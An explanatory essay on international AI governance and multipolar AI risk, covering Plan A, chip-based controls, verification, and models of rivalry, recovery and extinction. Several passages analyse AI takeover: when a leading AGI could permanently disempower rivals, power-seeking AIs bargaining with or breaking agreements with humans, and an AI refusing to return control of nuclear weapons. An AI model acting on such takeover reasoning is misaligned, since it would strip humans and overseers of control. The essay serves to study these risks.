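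So far, companies have gone further than governments. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown, which Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses. Later that month, the US and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel would help them talk in a crisis, but it doesn't oblige either government to stop anything.

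### When stopping some of them is enough

Stopping some of the systems is enough if the rest cannot do the damage people fear. If people fear a takeover, the strongest systems matter most. Suppose three of the ten operators run 80% of the world's AI computing. All three would stop 73% of the time, leaving the other seven with 20% of the computing. If people fear an engineered plague, a single one of those seven might be enough to cause it.

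Stopping only the leaders also gives the others time to catch up. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead over China in AI models at perhaps eight months. If American companies stopped alone, they might delay the next dangerous system by only about that long.

Control of the chip supply could make a partial stop last longer. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes a joint American and Chinese slowdown on this basis. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them. Large data centres are hard to hide because each uses as much electricity as a power station produces, and governments could trace most of the remaining chips through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5%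 of existing chips, and that a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them.

That estimate depends on how much computing a dangerous AI requires. Alexander warns that chips and algorithms improve every year, and that once university-grade hardware is enough, anyone could hide a few machines. Some uses of AI are also harder to check than data centres. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, outlines workable ways to verify agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. An agreement might therefore stop the training of new models while armies kept their AI-guided drones.

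### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models are the hardest to stop because their developers cannot take them back. If 10,000 people had downloaded a model and 99.9% of them deleted it on request, ten people would still have it and could make as many copies as they liked.

A copy still needs chips to run. Ten people with one server each could do much less than a company running a hundred thousand copies, so controlling large numbers of chips would limit the damage even if every copy survived. It would help least against harms that need little computing, such as advice on making a weapon.

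Plan A would ban further advanced open-weight models. That would make a shutdown easier, but it would also take away the AI that Buterin wants people to run on their own devices, where no company could switch it off. One of the plan's creators, replying to the critical essay, said the plan would still work without the ban. If that is right, governments could leave people this protection and rely on controlling chips instead.

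### Making terms with one power or many

A single ruling AI could settle with humanity in one agreement, because it would control everything the agreement covered. But it would have little reason to keep its word once people could no longer hurt it. Saklakov analyses this as a game between one AI and one human authority. In this game, if the AI would lose nothing by taking control, no stable peace exists, because people who understand its incentives will try to shut it down first, and the AI will expect them to.

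When there are several powers, one might punish another for breaking a promise. In 1839 Britain, France, Prussia, Austria and Russia guaranteed the neutrality of Belgium. When Germany invaded in 1914, Britain went to war, both to keep its promise and to stop Germany from controlling the coast opposite its own. Belgium recovered its independence after four years of occupation. A rival AI power might similarly defend an agreement with humans if breaking it would make a competitor dangerously strong.

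An AI power is less likely to punish another for breaking an agreement if the breach harms only humans. Suppose that punishing one of ten AI powers would make future agreements safer, which would be worth 27 in total to the other nine, or 3 each, and that the punishment would use up resources worth 18. All nine would benefit if they contributed equally. But none would act alone, because it would lose 18 to gain 3, and each would prefer to leave the punishment to the others.

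No one could sign an agreement on behalf of all the AI powers. A settlement with nine of them would not bind the tenth, a company founded the following year, or a new AI that one of the nine had built. An agreement also gives little protection if the signatories who keep it will not confront one that breaks it. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the other two imposed sanctions but did not fight.

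Saklakov conjectures that a single AI with nothing to lose from seizing power could destabilise a group of otherwise peaceful ones. If so, the calculation for ten operators applies to peace too. For ten AIs that each had an independent 90% chance of preferring peace, the chance that all ten preferred it would be only 35%. Strong signatories could make peace more likely by agreeing to restrain everyone else. But they would then be acting as one power on that issue, and humans would depend on that agreement lasting.

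### Chips that need several states' permission

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building joint control into AI hardware. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. The processor could prove to a foreign government that a training run had stayed below an agreed size without revealing anything else about the run. It could also block a large run until several states had approved it. If anyone tampered with the case, a separate detection system would erase the secret keys on both chips, and it might also disable the AI chip permanently.

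The design can help recovery by changing what happens when states disagree. Normally AI systems keep running unless everyone agrees to stop them. If chips needed a new licence from every state every three months, they would stop unless everyone agreed to continue. Suppose ten states each independently have a 20% chance of wanting to stop a dangerous system. All ten would want to stop it in about one in ten million cases, but at least one would in 89% of cases. Even an AI that had deceived nine of the governments would lose its computing power if the tenth did not renew its licence.

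However, one state could also stop everyone's chips over a trade dispute. If each state had a 2% chance of doing so in any quarter, at least one would do so in about 18% of quarters. In *Part III* of the same study, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest a compromise for shared rules. All the approving states would have to sign any change, but a majority could renew the existing rules. In the example, the chips would then stop only if at least five of the ten states refused, and the chance of that is 3%. Protecting against blackmail in this way therefore removes most of the protection against a system that only a minority of states has recognised as dangerous.

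If changes require every party's signature, a state could also discover a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules and then refuse to sign the repair. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make such an agreement unacceptable to major states. They think agreements that only verify compliance are more stable, because a state that detected cheating could immediately drop its own restraints.

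Aarne and Petrie also estimate when a state would gain by cheating on an agreement. Suppose keeping the present balance of power is worth 1 to a state, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. A state that cheats first and has a 75% chance of winning expects 1.125, which is more than it gets by keeping the agreement. If the race also carries more than about an 11% risk of catastrophe, the expected value falls below 1 and the state does better to keep the agreement. They put the threshold at roughly 10%. A government that considered catastrophe very unlikely would still want to cheat.

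Inspectors would also have to make sure nobody tampered with the chips during manufacture. If they took apart one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. A spy who needed only a few compromised chips to copy a powerful model would probably go undetected. Petrie and colleagues accept that the system could govern only the most advanced AI, that it would take years to develop, and that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave the system. No state currently has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips, which would slow any state that tried to leave.

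### A council with vetoes

Kokotajlo wants governments to regulate AGI development together. Discussing Buterin's essay, he says such joint regulation would be a hegemon only in the sense that the UN Security Council is, "not in the really dangerous sense". He thinks it could work even if attackers generally have the advantage over defenders, a condition that would undermine Buterin's alternative.

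Noah Weinberger, a political science student, replied that the Security Council is a poor model because China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto its decisions. Russia has used its veto to block action over Ukraine, and the United States has used its veto to protect allies. Weinberger thinks a binding AGI treaty is far off unless these five lose that power, and he expects agreements between middle powers such as Canada and the European Union instead.

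His objection is strong if the council has to agree before anyone stops, but weaker if it has to agree before anyone may train a more powerful system, because a veto would then keep things as they are. Governments would still need a way to enforce the veto, and they are more likely to give such a council authority while no member has a system it is desperate to use.

### Plan A

Plan A is the most detailed proposal for keeping many AI powers while letting people act together. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They jointly control the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies keep training models, but only up to a capability limit that rises at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s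 they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment.

Companies would also have to publish their training code and algorithms. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, argues that anyone with enough money could then build a leading AI, so the industry would come to resemble car making, with many suppliers in many countries. Governments would keep their own regulators and could check each other's work. Hidden projects would also benefit from the published methods, but the co-author thinks monitoring chips, which are much harder to smuggle than ideas, could keep this risk low.

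The plan is enforced by making each country's computers easy for the other to destroy. New American data centres are built in Mongolia, next to China, and new Chinese ones in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular messages from the other to keep running. If the agreement collapsed, the owners would be expected to destroy their own machines as they left, and both sides would fall back on smaller chip stockpiles agreed beforehand.

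The co-author gives a well-executed version a 95% chance of leading to a great future, compared with 50% for a simple limit on computing and 20% for no slowdown. These are personal judgements, and the 95% depends heavily on good execution. The same essay reports a colleague's estimate that any international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. It puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the agreement, or forcing its members to race, at about 20%.

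### Whether governments would carry out the threat

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if Plan A collapsed, the world would be in more danger than if nobody had tried it. Computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, every tenfold increase makes runaway AI improvement about five times faster. Runaway improvement that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Governments that need days to confirm a violation and agree on a response would be too late.

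Forethought doubts even more that they would choose to respond. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it strikes. Under Plan A, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that the United States would then destroy China's. China would also lose ground, because its computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth once both sides fell back on their stores. Forethought suggests leaving the decision to reliable AI systems that could bomb data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but people would give up the decision the plan was meant to preserve for them.

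A third strong power makes enforcement harder. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres might be within reach of China but not the United States. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy those centres, and China and Europe could cheat together. Forethought would instead begin by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly, because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy them.

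*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan includes almost no way to settle disagreements short of destruction. In the scenario, American regulators want to ban a Chinese training method, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until China gives in. Radar can detect a missile launch, but people would have to rely on experts who disagree with each other to learn that an AI project had become dangerous. A country less dependent on AI might also destroy everyone's computers to gain an advantage. One of the plan's creators replied that transparency and mutual vulnerability would still be better than the present situation, and invited proposals for a better procedure.

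### Who would be inside the agreement

The terms that would bring China into an agreement worry some Americans. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement. Plan A would let China nearly catch up. Forethought fears that if the agreement then failed, China might win the race and a single dictator might rule the world.

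Other countries would join mainly as observers with little or no vote, in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth. Alexander thinks the plan could manage without them. Friedman disagrees in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, because Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the countries that would host the data centres all have leverage. They would bargain over security guarantees, technology and exemptions. This would slow the agreement, but it might also give more people a say in it.

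Citizens would have less protection. The critical essay points out that inspectors could have physical access to almost everything people asked an AI. The plan's guarantee that companies will keep no record covers only about one chip in a million. A commenter on the essay objected more broadly that any plan designed to spread power has a similar version that concentrates it in the hands of whoever carries it out, and that those people would prefer that version. Publishing the methods and rules would help outsiders notice a switch to that version, but they would need some power of their own to reverse it.

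A total ban would avoid some of these problems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It argues that this would work technically if governments did it today, but that the political will does not exist. The 2025 version also accepts that the agreement would end the United States' lead and might expose sensitive information. Plan A argues that a long ban is unlikely to survive, and prefers to use the years before a breakdown to make AI safer.

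Verification research would be useful under either plan. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Chinese and Western researchers, examines how far the two countries could check each other's commitments. Unlike data centres in Mongolia, such work does not require either government to make itself vulnerable first.

Plan A keeps people in charge of the decisive weapons only until about 2040. If people are then confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs final authority over matters such as nuclear launches, while elected and other human leaders continue to make everyday policy. This is meant to prevent coups, wars and the collapse of the agreement. But an AI with the power to refuse a reckless launch order could also refuse to give the missiles back, so people would have to find any mistake in its values before the handover.

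## How long rivalry lasts, and repeated risk against one permanent loss

Plan A works only if the United States and China can still hold each other back in the late 2030s. Playing AI powers off against each other also requires the rivalry to last, as the Senecas found when the French left. So far, rivalry between powers has never ended. Bales points out that even after the Cold War, other countries and corporations were strong enough to check the United States. Advanced AI could end that rivalry if the first power to have it could disable all the others before they could defend themselves.

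### When the leading AI can defeat the rest

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race between an attack and a defence. They assume that an AGI that seeks power would prefer to have no rivals strong enough to interfere with its plans. An attack, in their sense, is anything that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence ready. The result depends on three lengths of time:

- Attack time (AT) is how long the leading AGI takes to plan and carry out an attack.
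- Defence time (DT) is how long its rival takes to plan and set up a defence.
- Lag time (LT) is how far the rival's development is behind the leader's.

The leader wins, and the world becomes unipolar, if

AT < LT + DT

Suppose the rival is 15 days behind and needs 10 days to build a defence. An attack that takes 20 days will succeed, and one that takes 30 days will fail. The condition favours the attacker, because the rival has to make up its lag as well as build its defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that both AGIs take equally long to become capable of attacking or defending, so the time this takes cancels out.

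Nobody knows the real values of the three times, but people can still work with guesses, for instance by putting a probability on each possible order. The table gives Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example for someone who expects the lag to last months, and attacks and defences to take days.

| Order, longest time first | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 70% | Yes |
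| Lag, defence, attack | 20% | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 1% | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 1% | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 4% | Perhaps |
| Attack, defence, lag | 4% | Perhaps |

The leader is sure to win whenever the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, so its chance of winning is at least 92%. If the attack time is the longest of the three, the outcome depends on the exact figures. With a 10-day attack and a five-day defence time, the leader would win if the lag were six days but not if it were four.

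The other method is to assume that each time follows a bell curve with a given average and standard deviation (a measure of how far the time is likely to be from the average). In these two examples, the figures could be in days.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (standard deviation 3) | 6 (standard deviation 1) | 3 (standard deviation 1) | Almost 100% |
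| 15 (standard deviation 3) | 30 (standard deviation 3) | 3 (standard deviation 1) | About 0.3% |

With a lag of 15 days, the rival has its defence ready on day 18 on average, 12 days before the attack. The 0.3% estimate depends on knowing the three times quite precisely. If every standard deviation were three times as large, the leader's chance would be about 18%.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect both the lag and the defence time to be longer than the attack time, partly because of research on hacking. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find one at random. The defender repairs the flaw it found, but the attack still works 99% of the time. If both keep searching until they have found all 100, the attacker has nothing left to exploit. Hacking therefore tends to favour attackers when both sides invest little, and may favour defenders when both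 invest a lot. A contest in the first days of AGI would probably be closer to the low-investment case.

### More rivals and uncertainty about who leads

An AGI that could win might still choose not to attack because it could also fail, which is why Buterin thinks imperfect defences could deter an AGI. But if failure would leave it no worse off than peace, it would attack however small its chance of winning. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making failure worse for the attacker, for example through sanctions by other AGIs.

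Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks. A lagging AGI can defeat the leader only if its attack time plus its lag is shorter than the leader's defence time. Suppose an attack takes six days, defence takes three, and one AGI is 60 days ahead. An AGI that knows it is ahead will almost certainly win, so it attacks. One that thinks it is equally likely to be 60 days ahead or behind has only about a 50% chance of winning. That is too low if, for example, peace is worth 70% as much to it as victory and failure is worth nothing. It also has more reason to spend its time on defence, since it may be the one in danger.

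Extra rivals make a unipolar outcome less likely because the leader has to defeat every one of them. If it had an independent 92% chance of beating each one, it would have a 66% chance of beating all five of five rivals and 43% of beating all ten of ten. The attack might also take longer if the leader had to divide its effort. But rivals running similar software could share a flaw, so one attack might defeat them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that more AGI projects would make it harder for people to agree not to build such systems, or to find and disable the dangerous ones.

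The benefit of secrecy about who leads depends on the model's assumption that the AGIs do not bargain. If they could make binding deals, the secrecy that makes each one cautious in the model might instead cause a war, because of the private information problem that Fearon described.

The model also treats the first encounter as final, so once an AGI has built a defence, no later attack can succeed. In reality, attackers would keep looking for new methods. If each year there were a 0.3% chance that some power would defeat all the others, the chance of this happening within a century would be about 26%.

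### Whether a six-month lead is enough

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about how far ahead the leading AI can safely be. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead is probably too big when AI is improving very fast, because he fears the stronger AI would think of a strategy the defenders had missed. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the best AI during that period and at least one of them had an aligned system. Davidson thinks six months "seems fine" because he expects a takeover to need years of construction. He sees this as a reason not to merge all AGI development into one project.

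If Davidson is right that an attack would take 24 months, defenders who are six months behind have 18 months to prepare. If they need 12, the rivalry survives. But if they never work out what kind of attack to expect, they may not have a defence even after 18 months, and a shorter lag would not help much. Kokotajlo and Davidson therefore disagree about both the size of the lead and whether defenders with a slightly weaker AI would know what to prepare for.

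The other difficulty is that a six-month lead may matter much more at one time than at another. Bostrom, whom Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, imagines an AI that takes nine months to go from human level to a crossover point, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model cannot reflect this, because whether an attack succeeds in it depends only on timing, not on how much stronger one side is. They accept that the shape of AI progress would matter if relative strength affected the odds of success.

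If the growth rate of AI strength keeps rising, a fixed lead in time can become a growing advantage in strength. Suppose each AI's strength is inversely proportional to the time it has left before its growth peaks, and two developers follow the same path six months apart. Two years before the leader's peak, it is 1.25 times as strong as the follower. Six months before the peak it is twice as strong, and one month before the peak it is seven times as strong. If strength instead doubled every year, the leader would always be about 1.4 times as strong.

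Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues cite, argues that with this kind of acceleration, a lead of only a few months could be decisive, because it could mean the difference between roughly human-level AI and substantially superhuman AI. He thinks the military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that such a lead is likely. Very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over a country with today's AI, but not over one whose AI was only slightly behind. Military strength may depend mainly on how many of the most important weapons, such as drones, a country has. A well-resourced rival could also steal the leader's model weights and catch up at once, if it had the skill to use and improve the model. The possibility of theft is a strong reason to doubt a long lead, but the rival would also need enough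 chips to run the model on a similar scale.

Rivals could also slow the leader down. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that great powers would attack a rival's data centres, by hacking or even with missiles, to stop it from building superintelligence alone. Delaney examines this prediction in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Such attacks could prolong the rivalry, but each one could also start a war.

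### How close the leading developers were in 2026

The leading American companies were very close. Stanford HAI (2026), an AI institute at Stanford University, reports ratings from March based on people's votes between pairs of models, on a scale like the one for chess players. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time. On a later index by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 points, and Meta's best model had 48.

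The lead also changed hands often. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), OpenAI looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025. Google's models then outperformed OpenAI's, and by spring Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses. In late April, GPT-5.5 put OpenAI back among the leaders on key benchmarks. A company that expects to lose its lead within months cannot be sure where it will stand when an attack is ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this kind of uncertainty would make AGIs cautious.

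Chinese developers were further behind, but estimates of the gap differ. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI's tests included some that had never been public, which are harder for developers to train for. It combined the results by estimating how hard each question was and how able each model was, much as examiners do when students have taken different exams.

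Open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January, according to the research group Epoch AI. In hacking, the ability that matters most for a fast attack, the gap was wider, at six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found the Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the most recent leading models. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

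These gaps suggest that several American companies would meet Kokotajlo's three-month condition if an intelligence explosion began now, while most Chinese developers would not. But the tests mainly cover released models. A company could be well ahead with a system it uses only internally, and its rivals might not find out until too late. Differences in spending could also separate the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If two companies started level and kept to those rates, one would be spending 2.4 times as much as the other after three years.

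### A rivalry that never ends

If no power could defeat the others, rivalry might last forever, which could be as bad for humans as permanent rule by one power. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill considers a scenario in which defence-dominance continues until technological maturity. If defenders always won, conquest would no longer change who held power, and the initial distribution of resources could persist indefinitely.

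Defence-dominance has so far always been temporary. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks the advantage might become permanent if civilisation spreads into space, because a star system could be very hard to take from its holder. Groups could trade or give away systems, but the first allocation would still strongly influence the final one. Whoever was strongest when settlement began would own nearly everything under a "finders keepers" rule, while the richest would win if governments auctioned the systems.

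The allocation of star systems might come surprisingly early. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival. Humans who wanted a share would need influence before the spacecraft left.

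Permanent defence-dominance would protect what humans still had, but they would probably never regain what they had lost. Suppose that ten AI powers held 98% of the world's resources and humans held 2%, and nobody could take anything by force. Humans would keep their 2%, but the coalitions that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope for would be useless, since no AI power could defeat another even with human help. This multipolar version of lock-in would be worst for humans if it began soon after they had lost most of their influence.

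MacAskill nevertheless expects one country, or a coalition of allies, to become far more powerful than all others. Progress during an intelligence explosion would speed up so much that even a small lead could soon become decisive.

### One gamble against a yearly risk

Lasting rivalry exposes people to danger every year, while accepting a single power is closer to taking one large risk. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a single power might be safer if conflict among AIs were common enough.

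Suppose rivalry carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, where a catastrophe is extinction or a permanent loss of human influence. The chance of avoiding it for *n* years is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% after a century. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, a single AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, and people lose if it doesn't. The chance of avoiding catastrophe under rivalry falls below 10% after about 229 years, so a longer rivalry is riskier than the single AGI.

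| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Chance of avoiding it for a century | Years until rivalry is worse than a gamble with a 10% chance of success | Years until rivalry is worse than a gamble with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,301 | 693 |
| 1% | 37% | 229 | 69 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 45 | 14 |
| 10% | 0.003% | 22 | 7 |

The table assumes that winning the gamble brings permanent safety, and it leaves out when the catastrophe comes. If rivalry carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, people have a 67% chance of 40 safe years, while the gamble has a 90% chance of ruin at the start. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today would have good reason to prefer rivalry even if it was certain to end badly eventually.

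The yearly risk might also fall, for instance as cities install the defences Buterin describes or as rivals find reliable ways to verify treaties. If it starts at 1% and falls by 2% of its value each year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is about 61%. The general rule is that this chance is roughly

e^(−*h*/*d*)

where *h* is the starting risk and *d* is the rate at which it falls. With *h* at 1%, rivalry beats the 10% gamble permanently as long as the risk falls by more than about 0.43% a year. Even slow, steady progress on safety therefore matters a great deal, but it must never stop. If the risk levelled off at 0.1% a year, catastrophe would still come sooner or later.

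Delay could be useful even if people meant to accept a single power in the end. Suppose they lived with a 1% yearly risk for 30 years and used the time to learn how to align AI, raising the chance of a good outcome under a single power from 10% to 50%. They would have a 74% chance of getting through the 30 years and a 37% chance of success overall, nearly four times the 10% chance if they accepted a single power immediately. The delay would be worthwhile if it raised the 10% chance to more than about 13.5%.

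*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) offers some experimental evidence about what makes rivalry more dangerous. It reports 320 games in which language models could go to war with each other. War broke out in 65% of the ordinary games, 81% of those with more players, and 42.5% of those in which the models could communicate. When the models knew that a game would last exactly 10 periods, every game ended in war.

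A language model loses nothing by going to war in a game, so the percentages can't be used to estimate real risk. The effect of a known ending is more interesting, because AI powers that expected one of them to gain a decisive advantage soon would be in a similar position. They would have little to gain by waiting, and the last years of a rivalry could be much more dangerous than the average year.

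### Recovery, collapse and extinction in one model

A yearly risk of catastrophe lumps together extinction and loss of influence, and it leaves out recovery. The following model separates them. It is an illustration made for this reference, and its rates are invented. It begins in a world of many AI powers where humans have already lost their influence, and four things can happen in any year:

- Humans regain their influence, at rate *r*.
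- Humans who have regained it lose it again, at rate *a*.
- The rivalry collapses into a singleton, through conquest or a merger, at rate *c*.
- Humans go extinct, at rate *x*.

A singleton in this model lasts forever and keeps humans in whatever position they held when it formed. The chance that humans end up with lasting influence is then

P = *c*/(*c* + *x*) × *r*/(*r* + *a* + *c* + *x*)

The fraction *c*/(*c* + *x*) is the chance that the rivalry ends in a singleton rather than extinction. The other fraction is the chance that humans have influence when it ends. The table starts with *r*, *a* and *c* at 2% a year and *x* at 0.5%, then changes one rate at a time.

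| Rates | Humans end with influence | Singleton, humans without influence | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rates | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| Recovery at 10% a year | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Recovery at 0.2% a year | 3% | 77% | 20% |
| Renewed loss at 0.2% a year | 34% | 46% | 20% |
| Collapse at 20% a year | 8% | 90% | 2% |
| Collapse at 0.2% a year | 12% | 16% | 71% |
| Extinction at 5% a year | 5% | 23% | 71% |

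How often humans regain influence makes the largest difference. If they seldom do, a long rivalry only postpones permanent exclusion or extinction. Reducing how often they lose influence again helps less, because they have to regain it first.

A longer rivalry can be better or worse for humans. If the rivalry collapses at a rate of 20% a year, it lasts about five years on average, and humans rarely recover in time. At 0.2% a year, it lasts about 143 years on average, and humans probably go extinct first. With the other rates at their starting values, the best rate of collapse is 1.5% a year, and the rivalry then lasts 50 years on average. If extinction were much less likely, a longer rivalry would be better. In MacAskill's frozen balance of power, both *r* and *c* are zero, so lasting longer would not make recovery more likely.

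Suppose that humans have a 5% chance of ever regaining influence under a singleton, whether they lost influence to it directly or it formed later from many powers. With the starting rates, humans who lose influence to many powers then have about a 27% chance of recovery, including the chance of recovering after a singleton forms without them. If the recovery rate is only 0.2% a year, they still have about a 7% chance. If, in addition, the extinction rate is 5% a year, their chance falls to 2%, and losing influence to a single power would have been easier to undo.

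The results would be much worse if a singleton did not preserve the position humans held when it formed. Suppose every new singleton had a 10% chance of sharing human values, whatever had happened before. At the starting rates, 80% of rivalries end in a singleton, so humans would have an 8% chance of a good one, compared with 10% if a single power had taken over at once. Rivalry would then postpone the same 10% chance and add a risk of extinction before it. It would improve human prospects only if people used the time to change which singleton forms or what it wants.

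The model also keeps the recovery rate constant, but if Mohseni's argument about leverage is right, that rate would fall as AIs stopped needing people. With the starting rates, humans have a 44% chance of recovering at least once before the rivalry ends. If the recovery rate instead halved every ten years, the chance would be about 19%, and nearly nine tenths of that chance would come in the first 20 years.
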